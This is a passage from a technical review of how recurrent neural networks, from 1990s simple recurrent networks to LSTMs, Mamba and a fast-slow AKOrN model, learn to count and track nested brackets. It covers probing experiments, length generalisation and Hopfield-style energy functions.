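The second language was Dyck-1, in which new brackets can open after others have closed. None of 300 networks learned it from random initial weights. Bodén and Blair then took 20 oscillating networks and 20 spirals that had learned the first language, and continued training them on strings that mostly resembled the simple nested ones. In the best configuration, six oscillating networks and five spirals passed an initial test of 20 more complicated strings, and all kept their type of solution. On another 100 strings, ten oscillating networks averaged 78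 correct and ten spirals averaged 52. Bodén and Blair acknowledge that this goes against the expected advantage of the spirals, which look better suited to Dyck-1 because an oscillating network has to carry the count back and forth between two regions whenever the string changes direction. Their stated criterion covers only the prediction at the end of each string, so a network that also signalled the end too early would not be penalized.

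### Holding one count while making another

Rodriguez and Wiles tested a restricted case of two bracket types, in which round brackets always enclose square ones, as in `((([[]])))`. The network has to retain the count of round brackets while it counts the square ones up and down. They trained networks with five hidden units on all 68 possible strings with up to 12 opening brackets. No network learned the whole set, and the best made one error on each of 28 strings. That network could still handle nine round brackets around nine square ones, although it had seen at most three square brackets inside nine round ones in training.

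Before training, Rodriguez and Wiles had designed a solution by hand in which a separate unit stored the outer count, but the trained network had no such unit. Instead, the outer count slightly shifted the state at the start of the square brackets, which affected the whole path through them. After the last square bracket closed, the states clustered by the number of round brackets, which the network could then count down. Rodriguez and Wiles describe the mechanism as a set of interdependent counters, not a stack. Rodríguez (2001), in *Simple Recurrent Networks Learn Context-Free and Context-Sensitive Languages by Counting*, later reported a task on which a network did store a count much as an explicit memory would.

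Two counts are enough here only because the types never alternate. A stack such as `([([` changes type three times, and a network that only counted would need another count for each change.

These dynamics can also handle strings of n a's, n b's and n c's, which a single stack cannot. In *Representation Beyond Finite States*, Wiles, Blair and Bodén describe networks with two or three hidden units that learned these strings. As the b's arrive, the network's state expands along one direction to count down the a's and contracts along another to prepare for the c's. A stack has to discard the a's to check the b's, so it has nothing left to compare with the c's. A network that handles nested brackets in this way has learned to match rates of contraction and expansion rather than to push and pop.

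### What a two-unit network makes visible

A two-dimensional plot shows the entire hidden state of a network with two hidden units. These researchers could therefore calculate the fixed points, draw where each symbol would move any state, and mark the line at which the prediction changes. Wiles and Elman also tested their explanation by slightly adjusting one network's recurrent weights by hand. This extended its range to n = 85, which is good evidence that they had understood how it counted.

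Such a complete view also helps in deciding what kind of machine the network is. Wiles and colleagues report a network that reached n = 49, trained by a method that kept random weight changes only if they improved its predictions. A finite automaton would need about 100 states to match it, while their description uses four eigenvectors. They argue that the shorter description is better because the network went beyond its training strings, which a list of states for those strings would not. Other researchers are more sceptical about reading any particular machine into a network's dynamics. Wiles and colleagues do accept that limited precision makes any such network a finite automaton in practice, and that noise makes it fail gradually as strings get deeper. At a contraction rate of 0.7, ten opening brackets shrink the displacement to about 3% of its initial size, so even modest noise would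 hide the count.

A plot of only two principal components loses much of this when the network has several hundred hidden units. Two states that coincide in the plot may be far apart in the other dimensions, and the next symbol may send them in different directions. A path that seems to settle at a fixed point may still be moving along a direction the plot omits. The fast-slow model's spring-shaped path in its PCA plot is therefore not enough to show that the model counts by spiralling. PCA also gives little weight to the deeper levels of a contracting code. At a rate of −0.7, the move from depth nine to depth ten is only 4% as long as the move from depth zero to depth one.

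Even with just five units, Rodriguez and Wiles could not easily plot an important contraction because it took place in four dimensions, so they relied on distances in the full hidden state instead. After five round brackets had opened and two had closed, the state was nearly the same whether or not square brackets had come in between, with a total difference of less than 0.08 across the five units.

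## Depth counting and stack contents in LSTM networks

The small networks of the 1990s counted brackets by shrinking and stretching a distance, because a simple recurrent network squashes its whole state at every step. An LSTM carries its cell state forward without squashing it, so it can count by addition. For one memory cell the update is

c_t = f_t × c_(t−1) + i_t × g_t

h_t = o_t × tanh(c_t).

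Here f, i and o are the forget, input and output gates, and the candidate g is the new content, between −1 and 1. If f and i stay at 1, and g is +1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing one, the cell holds the depth.

Real gates only come close to 1. Suppose the weighted sum entering the forget and input gates is 6 for every symbol, and the sum entering the candidate is 4 for an opening bracket and −4 for a closing one. With two brackets already open, one more pair gives:

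| Symbol read | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | Cell before | Cell after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | 0.9975 | 0.9975 | 0.9993 | 2.000 | 2.992 |
| `)` | 0.9975 | 0.9975 | −0.9993 | 2.992 | 1.988 |

The count should return to 2 but ends 0.012 short, because the forget gate removes about 0.25% of the cell's value at every step. This hardly matters over short strings, but if a bracket stayed open for 200 symbols, its contribution would shrink to 0.61 before the closing bracket subtracted 1. Larger weights remove the problem, because in 32-bit arithmetic a gate rounds to exactly 1 once its input exceeds about 17, and the candidate does so above about 9.

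The hidden state shows the count less clearly than the cell state. With the output gate at 1, depths of 0, 1, 2 and 3 give hidden values of 0, 0.76, 0.96 and 0.995, and from depth 10 upwards the value rounds to exactly 1. This is harmless for Dyck-1, since the output layer only has to distinguish depth zero from all other depths. An analyst can read the exact depth from the cell state.

The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, has no separate cell state. Its new state is a weighted average of the old state and a new value between −1 and 1, so its units stay within that range and can't keep adding 1.

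### The counters that training found

In *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019) tested whether training finds such a counter. They trained small networks on strings of 2 to 50 symbols to predict the set of legal next symbols at each step, and counted a string as correct only if every set was right. Besides Dyck-1 and Dyck-2, they used "shuffle" languages, in which each bracket type must balance separately but different types may cross, so `([)]` is valid. A shuffle of two types needs two counters and no stack. Each language had 10,000 training strings, except the shuffle of six types, which had 30,000. The table gives the LSTM's median score over ten runs.

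| Language | Hidden units | Strings of 2–50 symbols | Strings of 52–100 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| Shuffle of two types | 4 | 100% | 99.35% |
| Shuffle of six types | 8 | 100% | 98.14% |
| Dyck-2 | 4 | 31.29% | 0.20% |

The GRU's median was 84% on the longer Dyck-1 strings, and the simple recurrent network's was 7%. An LSTM with a single hidden unit also learned Dyck-1, and its cell value rose with each opening bracket and fell with each closing one. In an LSTM trained on the shuffle language with six bracket types, six of the eight cells each tracked the depth of one bracket type.

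The second and fourth rows make a clean comparison because Suzgun and colleagues generated the strings for both from the same Dyck-2 grammar and used LSTMs of the same size. Only the correct answers differed. After `([`, the next closing bracket can be `)` or `]` in the shuffle but must be `]` in Dyck-2. The networks could therefore count each bracket type separately but not keep track of the order in which the brackets had opened.

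The Dyck-2 failure is weaker evidence about LSTMs in general, because even the best run got only 52% of its training strings right. The networks were also very small, with four units each. In the hand-built LSTM of Hewitt and colleagues, four units hold a stack of two brackets. Bhattamishra and colleagues later trained LSTMs that handled Dyck-2 at the training lengths, some with only eight units, and suggested that their more extensive tuning explained the difference.

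Suzgun and colleagues also trained a four-unit LSTM to predict only the last bracket of a Dyck-2 string. It quickly reached perfect accuracy, but its cell values looked like "some complex form of counting" rather than a stack. Counting is enough for this task. When only the final bracket is missing, exactly one bracket type has more opening than closing brackets, and a counter for each type can identify it.

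### Counting in LSTMs trained on newspaper text

Shibata, Uchiumi and Mochihashi (2020), in *How LSTM Encodes Syntax*, looked for similar behaviour in larger LSTMs trained on *Wall Street Journal* sentences. Even with raw text, the forget gates mostly took values near 0 or 1, and the amounts added to the cells clustered near −1, 0 and 1. As a result, the cell values clustered around whole numbers, although nothing in the architecture forces them to.

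But whole-number steps don't show what a cell is counting, so Shibata and colleagues inserted each sentence's phrase structure into the training data as bracket symbols. With one kind of bracket and no words, the best single cell had a correlation of 0.997 with depth. The correlation was 0.998 with the words left in and 0.9995 for brackets taken from Lisp programs. The cell moved in steps of about 1 and finished every sentence near −2, which would make the end of a sentence easy to recognise.

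When each bracket was labelled with its phrase type, such as noun phrase or verb phrase, no single cell followed the depth of a type as closely as with unlabelled brackets. A weighted sum of many cells still did, with a correlation of 0.983 for verb-phrase depth without words and 0.995 with them. The relationship was positive but weaker in the LSTM trained on raw text, which contained no brackets, so the network would have had to infer the phrases from the words.

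The networks with labelled brackets rarely mistook one type of closing bracket for another. This does not by itself show that they used a stack, because the contents of a phrase also give clues to its type. For example, an article followed by a noun suggests a noun phrase, even if the network has not stored the type of the opening bracket. Artificial bracket strings avoid this confound because their bracket types are random.

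### Early failures with several bracket types

Two studies from 2018 had already found that LSTMs struggled when they had to match bracket types. *Can Recurrent Neural Networks Learn Nested Recursion?* (Bernardy, 2018) used five types. Bernardy trained on 102,400 samples from the 131,250 possible strings of ten brackets, none of which goes deeper than five levels. For the test, he added five opening brackets before such a string and the matching closing brackets after it. He scored only the closing brackets, so guessing among the five types would give 20% accuracy.

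The accuracy of an LSTM with 40 units fell to about 60% at its worst position, then recovered to nearly 90% on the outermost brackets, which it had to store for longest. Bernardy proposes that the network counted the depth, stored the first symbol separately, and closed that first bracket when the count indicated that the string was about to end. This shortcut would not reliably store the brackets in between, which fits the dip. He inferred it from the accuracies and did not inspect the cells. Quadrupling the number of units did not remove the dip, while a network with a built-in stack made no errors.

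He also tested longer strings that stayed within the depths used in training. The LSTM's accuracy on these strings never fell below 88%, so the new depths reduced accuracy more than the extra length did.

Sennhauser and Berwick (2018), in *Evaluating the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Context-Free Grammars*, trained LSTMs on half a million strings of 100 symbols with two bracket types. The network read part of a string and had to predict the type of the closing bracket that came next. With 50 units, it was wrong 0.38% of the time. They then restricted training to certain distances between an opening bracket and its partner (2, 6, 10 and so on). On the missing distances, a 10-unit network made 5.4 times as many errors as on the trained ones, and for large networks the ratio was between 8 and 14. Sennhauser and Berwick argue that a network with the right rules would generalise, and conclude that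 theirs had learned a statistical approximation instead.

They also froze the LSTM and trained decoders on its hidden and cell states. The depth decoder was off by 1.34 levels on average with 50 units and by 7.04 with two. They then trained a second LSTM to reproduce the preceding symbols from the state of a 20-unit network. It got the type of the fourth-to-last symbol wrong less than 1.8% of the time if that symbol still mattered for a future prediction, and 33% of the time if its pair had already closed. Guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. The network had kept the open brackets and discarded most of the closed ones, much as a stack would.

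The task probably explains why the network retained bracket types so well and depth so poorly. Whenever the network had to make a prediction, the next symbol was always a closing bracket, so it never had to determine whether the stack was empty and could do the task without a depth counter.

### Bounded depth and the first probes

In 2020, Bhattamishra and colleagues reconciled some of these conflicting results by separating length from depth. Limiting depth to 10 clearly helped the LSTM on Dyck-2, and it helped more when there were more bracket types. On Dyck-4, the LSTM handled 50.7% of strings of 52 to 100 symbols perfectly without the limit and 95.1% with it. With the limit, it still handled 87.0% of strings of 102 to 150 symbols perfectly. When they trained on depths up to 15 and tested one level deeper at a time, accuracy declined gradually.

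This agrees with Bernardy's results, but it doesn't explain why Sennhauser and Berwick's networks did badly on distances that fell between the ones they had trained on. That failure remains the stronger evidence against a learned rule.

Bhattamishra and colleagues ran two probing experiments on Dyck-2. In the first, they trained a small network with one hidden layer of 32 units to predict depth from the cell states of an already trained LSTM. The probe reached 100% accuracy on new strings, where a string counted as correct only if the predicted depth was right at every step. Because the probe was nonlinear, this result shows that the cell state determines the depth, but not that a single cell or direction holds it.

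To predict the stack contents, Bhattamishra and colleagues attached ten linear classifiers to the hidden state, one for each stack position. Each classifier labelled its position "round", "square" or "empty". They trained the classifiers together with the LSTM, adding the classifiers' average error, weighted by 1/20, to the LSTM's own training error. The training strings had up to 50 symbols and a depth of at most 10. According to the paper, the model could predict the stack elements both at these lengths and in strings of 52 to 150 symbols.

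They report the scores for the stack elements only as a plot of averages over the ten positions. These averages can overstate how well the network does, because the deep positions are usually empty and so easy to predict. They therefore also plot recall, which covers only strings that reach a given position.

The larger difficulty is that the classifiers were trained jointly with the LSTM, so unlike ordinary probes, they helped shape the hidden state they were reading. In the hand-built LSTM of Hewitt and colleagues, the hidden state contains only the top bracket, and the rest stay in the cell state. An LSTM trained on brackets alone might do the same, and adding the ten classifiers would push it towards a different arrangement. The experiment shows that an LSTM can learn to represent its whole stack in the hidden state if training rewards this. Bhattamishra and colleagues say it is not entirely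 clear how trained LSTMs perform the task.

### Precision, stability and newer recurrent models

In *Precision, Stability, and Generalization*, Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024) questioned whether the LSTM's counter is stable. They trained networks to accept or reject whole strings of up to 40 symbols, then tested them on strings of 41 to 500 symbols. The incorrect strings differed from correct ones by edits to at most a quarter of the symbols. On Dyck-2, four-unit LSTMs averaged 87% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 8 points and a best run of 99%. LSTMs with random recurrent weights, in which only the output layer was trained, still averaged 70%. Much of a good score on this kind of test can therefore come without any learned memory.

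In plots of an LSTM's states on Dyck-1, the cell value changed steadily during a run of opening brackets but collapsed when a closing bracket arrived. The proposed explanation is a mismatch in training: the output layer reads only the hidden state, which soon saturates, so training does little to keep the cell's count accurate. The LSTMs tested averaged 83% on Dyck-1.

Suzgun and colleagues' LSTMs, by contrast, counted up and down through strings of 100 symbols almost without error. Those networks received a correct answer after every symbol, while Dave and colleagues' networks received only one per string. The collapse probably resulted from that sparse feedback, and it doesn't show that LSTMs cannot hold a stable count.

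The problem reappeared in a larger LSTM that did get feedback at every step. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained four-layer networks to output the exact depth of Dyck-2 strings, up to a maximum of 10. A linear probe could read the depth almost perfectly by the second layer of the LSTM, the GRU and two versions of Mamba, which is unsurprising because the networks were trained to output it. But after training on strings of 40 symbols, the LSTM's accuracy at 120 symbols was only 61.6%, and Mamba's was 52.4%.

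These figures look much worse than those of Bhattamishra and colleagues, who also capped the depth at 10. But exact depth is a stricter test of a counter, because an error of one level makes Jiang's answer wrong, while the set of legal symbols usually stays the same if the count is slightly off. Jiang's strings also open brackets more often than they close them until they have to start closing, so longer strings probably have a larger share of their symbols at great depths. A perfect probe score at the training length evidently does not guarantee that the counter will keep working on longer strings.

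Sarrof and colleagues found a similar weakness in Mamba. It learned several counting languages perfectly at the training lengths but generalized less well than transformers to longer strings. Two-layer Mamba models learned bounded-depth Dyck languages, as the researchers' theory predicted. Takashiro and colleagues used LSTM and Mamba baselines in their test with 30 bracket types.

The extended LSTM, or xLSTM, has two versions. The sLSTM keeps the original LSTM's feedback from the previous hidden state to the gates, while the mLSTM drops it so that it can process a string in parallel. *xLSTM* (2024) argues that this feedback is necessary for problems that require tracking a state. The feedback would matter for brackets too, because the gates in the hand-built LSTM stack use the previous hidden state to find the top of the stack. A model without it has to get the depth from an earlier layer,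 as in Sarrof and colleagues' two-layer construction.

The published tests of xLSTM don't establish how well it stores a stack. For instance, *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024) compares both versions of xLSTM with Mamba on modular arithmetic and parity. The parity task is to decide whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, which takes only one bit of memory.

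### Depth without type, and type without depth

Jiang also ran an experiment that separates the two variables directly, but only with Mamba and transformers. One group of models learned to report the depth of Dyck-2 strings, and another learned to report the type of the top bracket on the same strings. He then probed both groups for the type of the top bracket just after a closing bracket had exposed it, using only cases where the top bracket had opened at least eight symbols earlier. He matched the test cases so that neither the bracket counts nor the last four symbols predicted the answer, which made chance accuracy 50%.

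In the third of the four layers, the probe identified bracket type with 80% accuracy in the Mamba models trained on type and 50% in those trained on depth. For transformers, the figures were 96% and 54%. A small model can therefore track depth well while keeping almost no information about which brackets are open. In larger, pretrained models, this difference disappeared when Jiang compared them at equal task accuracy.

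Sennhauser and Berwick's LSTM shows the opposite case, in which a decoder could recover bracket types well but depth only roughly. What these networks store seems to depend heavily on what their training requires, so finding one variable in a network is weak evidence about whether it also stores the other.

The account of how LSTMs track depth is fairly complete. The equations show how a cell can count, researchers have observed individual cells counting in networks of one unit and of a thousand, and the main open problem is how long the count stays accurate. For bracket type, studies have found that LSTMs can match several types at bounded depth and that decoders can recover some open brackets. None of these studies identified which cells hold the second or third bracket on the stack, or how the network brings it back to the top after a pop.

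## A fast-slow recurrent model tested on long bracket strings

An ordinary LSTM updates its state once per symbol. The fast-slow recurrent model (FSRM) of Takashiro and colleagues updates its state several times before the next symbol arrives. It processes each bracket in four steps:

1. An encoder turns the bracket into a set of vectors, C.
2. The recurrent core R, a block of layers with fixed weights, updates the state Z five times, using the same weights and the same C each time.
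3. A decoder reads the updated state and predicts the closing bracket.
4. The model keeps the updated state as its starting point for the next bracket.

With s counting brackets and t counting updates, the rule is

Z_s(t+1) = R(Z_s(t), C_s), for t = 0, …, T − 1

Z_(s+1)(0) = Z_s(T).

The fast-slow model updates its state five times per bracket (T = 5). With T = 1, it would be an ordinary recurrent network. The state starts as random vectors and never resets within a string. Looped transformers also apply the same layers repeatedly, but to a fixed input, so they need the whole string at once. The fast-slow model's memory stays the same size however long the string gets.

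The hand-built networks of Hewitt and colleagues push or pop in a single update, so processing brackets doesn't strictly require the extra updates. Extra updates might still help training, for instance by giving the state time to settle after each bracket so that small errors don't accumulate.

### The AKOrN core

The core R can be almost any block of layers. The default combines AKOrN with a feed-forward network (FFN), a small network that mixes the entries within each token's vector. Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, built AKOrN from Yoshiki Kuramoto's model of oscillators that synchronise. In Kuramoto's model, each oscillator has an angle θ_i that changes at the rate

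ω_i + Σ_j J_ij sin(θ_j − θ_i).

The constant ω_i is the speed of oscillator i on its own. A positive J_ij pulls the angles of oscillators i and j together, and a negative one pushes them towards opposite sides of the circle.

AKOrN replaces each angle with a vector x_i of length 1, which is a point on a sphere. One update is

y_i = c_i + Σ_j J_ij x_j

Δx_i = Ω_i x_i + y_i − ⟨y_i, x_i⟩ x_i

x_i → (x_i + γ Δx_i) / ‖x_i + γ Δx_i‖.

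The vector y_i is the total pull on x_i. It combines c_i, which comes from the current input, with the pulls from the other vectors. Attention sets the strengths J_ij of these pulls by comparing the tokens' current vectors, so the strengths can change from one update to the next.

Part of the pull points along x_i and would only change its length. Subtracting ⟨y_i, x_i⟩ x_i removes that part and leaves the part tangent to the sphere. The term Ω_i x_i is perpendicular to x_i and rotates it. Training sets both Ω_i and the step size γ. A step along the tangent ends slightly outside the sphere, so the last line scales the vector back to length 1.

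Suppose a single two-dimensional vector starts at 0° and a constant pull of length 1 draws it towards 53.1°. With a step size of 0.5 and no rotation, five updates move it to 21.8°, 36.4°, 44.6°, 48.8° and 51.0°. If Ω also rotates it with strength 0.1, it settles 5.7° beyond the direction of the pull, where the rotation and the pull cancel. If the rotation were stronger than the pull, the vector would keep circling indefinitely.

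This vector could not serve as a memory, because it ends up near 53.1° from almost any starting angle. The model can remember an earlier bracket only if the vectors hold each other in place. Several vectors that pull strongly on one another can keep a shared direction while the input pulls only weakly on the group. The model's memory therefore depends on the couplings it learns in training.

A token's state consists of many short vectors, and *Steering Recurrent Reasoners at Inference Time with Readout Feedback* (2026) explains that projection and rescaling act on each one separately. For brackets, Takashiro and colleagues list four numbers per vector. In the original AKOrN design, the readout computes weighted sums of the vectors and passes on only the lengths of these sums. Miyato and colleagues chose this because the relative directions of the vectors carry much of the information. Rotating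 all the vectors together can leave the output unchanged.

### Two layers and a short queue

The bracket model has two of these recurrent layers. The first receives the current bracket, updates its state five times and produces a readout, which enters a queue of the last four readouts. The second layer's state has four parts, one for each place in the queue. This layer receives the queue and its own readout from the previous bracket, updates its state five times and produces a new readout. A classifier uses that new readout to predict the closing bracket.

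The queue alone can't serve as the stack, because after five opening brackets the readout from the first has left it. Later readouts may still carry information about that bracket because the first layer never resets. Over thousands of symbols, the model can retain information about an open bracket only in the states that its layers carry forward.

The queue gives the second layer direct access to a short stretch of recent history, which might help it with a repeating pattern. The Mamba baseline has a similar window because its layers include a convolution over four symbols. The published ablations vary the core, the number of updates and weight sharing, but not the queue, so the queue's contribution is unclear.

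### Training and results on long strings

Takashiro and colleagues trained the model on 10,000 random Dyck-(30, 5) strings of 10 to 40 symbols. The target was the closing bracket that matches the top of the stack. Training took 30 passes through the data in batches of 256, or about 1,200 weight updates. They report averages over three random seeds.

The out-of-distribution test used 1-regular runs, in which one bracket stays open while pairs of brackets open and close above it. On these runs, the accuracy of the LSTM, Mamba2 and transformer baselines declined soon after the strings exceeded the training length. The fast-slow model still had a per-symbol accuracy of about 80% at 100,000 symbols, 2,500 times the length of the longest training string. Takashiro and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, an open-weight language model, on the same short strings. It stayed accurate for longer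 than the chatbots they tested, but its accuracy had fallen to about 50% by 20,480 symbols.

The chatbots were Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.0 Pro and GPT-5.1, all from late 2025. Their prompt included the stack algorithm and an instruction not to run code. Accuracy fell quickly with length, and output limits (32,000 or 64,000 tokens, including reasoning) made testing unreliable beyond roughly 1,000 symbols. These results are weak evidence about current language models, and any model that can run code could solve the task with a few lines of Python.

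The fast-slow model was by far the smallest in the comparison.

| Model | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Fast-slow model | 1.41 million |
| Mamba | 16.5 million |
| Transformer | 21.3 million |
| LSTM | 37.1 million |
| Qwen3-4B | about 4 billion |

The LSTM's total of 37.1 million weights is puzzling, because the two layers of 512 units listed in the paper would have only about 4.2 million. Most of the weights must be elsewhere in the model.

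The larger baselines may have overfitted the 10,000 short training strings. Takashiro and colleagues tested whether size hurts their own model, but only on mazes. Versions with 1.16, 3.35 and 11.39 million parameters scored 69%, 67% and 73% on mazes larger than those in training. Greater size didn't hurt the model there, but the baselines have a different architecture and the bracket task is different, so this result doesn't rule out overfitting.

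Hewitt and colleagues' LSTMs learned bounded bracket languages with up to 128 bracket types, so the baselines' failure here also doesn't show that LSTMs can't learn them. Those LSTMs trained on 20 million symbols, while the whole training set here has at most 400,000. The experiment measures what each model learns from a small number of short strings, and Takashiro and colleagues say the difficulty is in learning the rule rather than expressing it.

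*Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* offers a possible explanation for such declines. Its "unexplored states hypothesis" is that recurrent models fail on long inputs when training has exposed them to only a small part of the states they can reach. An LSTM's cell values can keep growing on longer strings until they leave the range seen in training. AKOrN's vectors always have length 1, so they can't drift by growing, but their directions can still form unfamiliar combinations.

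### What 80% accuracy means

A model that has completely lost the retained bracket would score 50%, as Qwen does, because half of the answers in a 1-regular run need only the newest bracket. An overall score of 80% means the model gets the retained bracket right at least 60% of the time, and exactly 60% if it always gets the newest one right. That is far better than guessing, so the model clearly retains a great deal, but its memory is less reliable than the 80% suggests.

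The average also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. If the model occasionally lost the retained bracket at random and never recovered it, an average of 60% over 100,000 symbols would correspond to roughly one loss per 90,000 symbols, and overall accuracy at 20,480 symbols would be about 95%. If it instead lost some bracket types almost immediately and held the others indefinitely, accuracy would level off. Takashiro and colleagues write that the model "maintains" about 80% up to 20,480 symbols, which fits a plateau better than a slow decline.

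A plateau would change how we interpret the score at length 100,000. If the model returns to nearly the same state after every completed pair, it can hold the bracket through any number of further pairs. The score would then depend mainly on how many of the 30 types have such a stable state, and very little on string length. Differences between seeds could also produce the 80% average, for example if two runs scored 95% and one scored 50%.

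Scoring whole strings, as Bhattamishra and colleagues do, would help distinguish these cases. If the model always gets the newest bracket right, the share of perfect strings could be from zero to about 60%. Even a perfect score would be no evidence about brackets below the retained one. The paper's probes of the hidden state are more useful for those.

The paper's first version, published under a different title, reported about 90% accuracy at 100,000 symbols. Takashiro and colleagues took that figure from the seed with the highest accuracy at 2,560 symbols. By the same arithmetic, 90% overall means at least 80% on the retained bracket, compared with 60% in the revised version. The 60% figure is a better guide to what a new training run would achieve.

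The revised paper selects models by in-distribution accuracy instead. For the comparison of cores, this accuracy appears to be measured on random strings of 1,280 to 2,560 symbols. If so, long strings still influenced the choice of learning rate, although the models never trained on strings that long.

### Which cores work

Takashiro and colleagues compared 13 cores on bracket strings, keeping the rest of the model and the training procedure the same. They adjusted the cores' widths so that each model had between 1.18 and 1.42 million parameters. These controls make the comparison much fairer than the one with the large baselines. The test strings were 1-regular runs of 1,280 to 2,560 symbols.

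They explain the results with two properties of the core. A core has a "state-dependent transition" if it multiplies part of the state by coefficients that depend on the state. Attention does this because it computes its weights from the current vectors, whereas a simple recurrent network multiplies its state by the same matrix at every step. A core has "feature-wise mixing" if it combines the entries within each token's vector nonlinearly, as an FFN does.

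Most of the cores that did well had both properties, including the transformer and AKOrN with an FFN. The MLP-Mixer core mixes features but combines tokens with fixed weights, and it scored well below the stronger cores.

However, the two properties don't fully predict the results. Takashiro and colleagues classify LSTM and Mamba2 cores as already having both, yet adding an FFN markedly improved these cores on brackets and made them slightly worse on mazes. They explain this by saying that brackets need more feature-wise mixing than mazes do. That is plausible, but they classify cores only by whether they have this mixing and don't measure how much. State-dependent coefficients also aren't necessary in principle, because the simple recurrent network that Hewitt and colleagues built by hand doesn't use them. The ablation is therefore evidence about what networks learn in training and doesn't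 establish which ones could represent a stack.

The success of other cores also weakens the case that AKOrN is special. In the paper's first version, an LSTM core did worse on mazes than AKOrN and a transformer core, which Takashiro and colleagues took as a sign that self-organising dynamics were crucial. The revised version reports that an LSTM core with an FFN competes with the transformer-based cores, and recommends AKOrN more modestly, for its stable performance. The unit sphere is therefore probably not essential for handling long strings.

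Besides using a different number of updates from the standalone LSTM baseline, this LSTM core runs over several tokens within each update and takes the sum of the state and the encoded input as its input. The gap between the two therefore can't be attributed to repeated updating alone.

### Repeated updates and shared weights

The paper's ablations of T and weight sharing used mazes rather than brackets. The model's input was the 7 × 7 region around a navigator moving through the maze, and it had to output the shortest route from start to goal. Training mazes measured 19 × 19 cells and test mazes 39 × 39. The table gives accuracy on the larger mazes, with the standard deviation across seeds.

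| Updates per observation | Weights | Relative number of parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shared | 1 | 30.6% ± 13.5 |
| 2 | Shared | 1 | 43.1% ± 18.6 |
| 4 | Shared | 1 | 59.5% ± 3.6 |
| 5 | Shared | 1 | 61.2% ± 1.9 |
| 8 | Shared | 1 | 67.3% ± 0.6 |
| 16 | Shared | 1 | 67.3% ± 3.2 |
| 5 | Separate | 2 | 50.9% ± 9.8 |
| 10 | Separate | 3 | 44.5% ± 16.4 |

More updates clearly helped, up to about eight. Results also varied much less across seeds, which suggests that repeated updates make a good solution easier to find.

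The evidence for weight sharing is weaker. With five updates, shared weights beat separate ones by about ten points on large mazes, but the separate-weight runs varied by a similar amount. On mazes of the training size, the shared model scored 96.8%, five separate layers 91.3% and ten separate layers 77.5%. Their accuracies on large mazes were 63%, 56% and 57% of those scores, respectively. The shared model's advantage over five separate layers comes mostly from generalising better to larger mazes, while its advantage over ten comes mostly from learning the original task better.

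It is uncertain how far these results carry over to brackets. Finding a route requires the model to combine many partial views, which could well take several rounds of computation, while a push or pop is a single small change. The maze ablations make it plausible that T = 5 helps on brackets, but confirming this would require testing a range of T values on Dyck-(30, 5). The updates also add running time. On a separate set of navigation tasks, the model with T = 5 ran about three times slower than the Mamba and transformer baselines, partly because its code was less optimised.

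Takashiro and colleagues have not released their code or data. Other researchers could attempt a reconstruction from Miyato and colleagues' public AKOrN code and the fast-slow paper's pseudocode for the two-layer model, but they would have to choose between two designs because the pseudocode changed between versions. The first version adds the second layer's previous readout to the queue as part of that layer's input, while the revised version adds it directly to the layer's state.

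## An energy-like scalar and what it shows about depth and bracket type

The AKOrN core has a formula for an energy, a single number computed from the core's vectors and their input. As brackets open and close in the fast-slow model, one layer's energy follows bracket type and the other's follows depth. How much we can conclude from this depends on what an energy can guarantee, and those guarantees were first established for a much simpler network.

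### Energy in a Hopfield network

In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network that stores patterns and recovers them from damaged copies. Each unit s_i is either +1 or −1, and a weight w_ij sets how strongly unit j pushes unit i to agree with it. The network updates one unit at a time, setting it to the sign of its total input, u_i = Σ_j w_ij s_j. The energy is

E = −½ Σ_ij w_ij s_i s_j.

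The energy is low when units with positive weights between them agree and units with negative weights between them disagree. If the weights are symmetric (w_ij = w_ji) and no unit connects to itself, flipping a unit to match its input lowers the energy by 2|u_i|, and leaving a unit alone keeps the energy the same. The energy therefore never rises, and since the network has finitely many states, it must eventually stop changing.

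Setting the weights to w_ij = p_i p_j stores a pattern p. With four units and the pattern (+1, +1, −1, −1), the energy is −6 at the pattern, 0 if one unit is wrong and +2 if two are wrong. In a copy with one error, the wrong unit receives an input of 3 towards its correct value, so correcting it lowers the energy by 6. The stored pattern is therefore an energy minimum, and the network moves to it from nearby states.

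A Lyapunov function is a quantity that never rises as a system evolves. A network without symmetric weights may not have one. For example, a network might have two units, where the first copies the second and the second takes the opposite value to the first. If it starts at (+1, +1) and the units update in turn, second unit first, it goes through (+1, −1), (−1, −1) and (−1, +1), then returns to (+1, +1) and repeats the cycle. A quantity that fell at any step would have to rise again before the network returned to its starting state.

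### From two values to directions on a sphere

Kuramoto's oscillators have a similar energy, which replaces the product s_i s_j with the cosine of the angle between two oscillators. If every angle is 0° or 180°, the cosines are +1 or −1 and the formula becomes Hopfield's. *Autonomous Learning of Attractors for Neuromorphic Computing with Wien Bridge Oscillator Networks* (2025) calls the Kuramoto energy the natural generalisation of Hopfield's to oscillating states, and reports that it describes a circuit of electronic oscillators well.

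AKOrN replaces the angles with unit vectors x_i and adds an input c_i for each vector. Miyato and colleagues define its energy as

E = −½ Σ_ij x_i·(J_ij x_j) − Σ_i c_i·x_i.

For two vectors at an angle θ, with every J_ij equal to 0.5 (including J_11 and J_22) and no input, this gives

E = −½(1 + cos θ).

The energy is 0 when the vectors point in opposite directions, −0.5 at 90° and −1 when they are aligned.

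The input term works the same way. The previous section followed one vector as it turned from 0° towards a constant pull at 53.1°. If we ignore the vector's constant self-coupling, its energy is −0.600 before the first update and falls to −0.854, −0.958, −0.989, −0.997 and −0.999 over the five updates.

Miyato and colleagues prove that the energy never rises under these conditions:

- each coupling J_ij is an ordinary number, and J_ij = J_ji;
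- all the vectors share one rotation Ω;
- the rotation has no effect on the input (Ωc_i = 0).

The proof splits the rate of change of E into the effects of the pulls and the rotation. A pull y_i moves its vector along the part of y_i tangent to the sphere, which changes E at a rate of minus that part's squared length, so the pulls never increase E. The rotation doesn't change E, because turning all the vectors together preserves the angles between them, and a rotation that leaves c_i fixed also preserves c_i·x_i.

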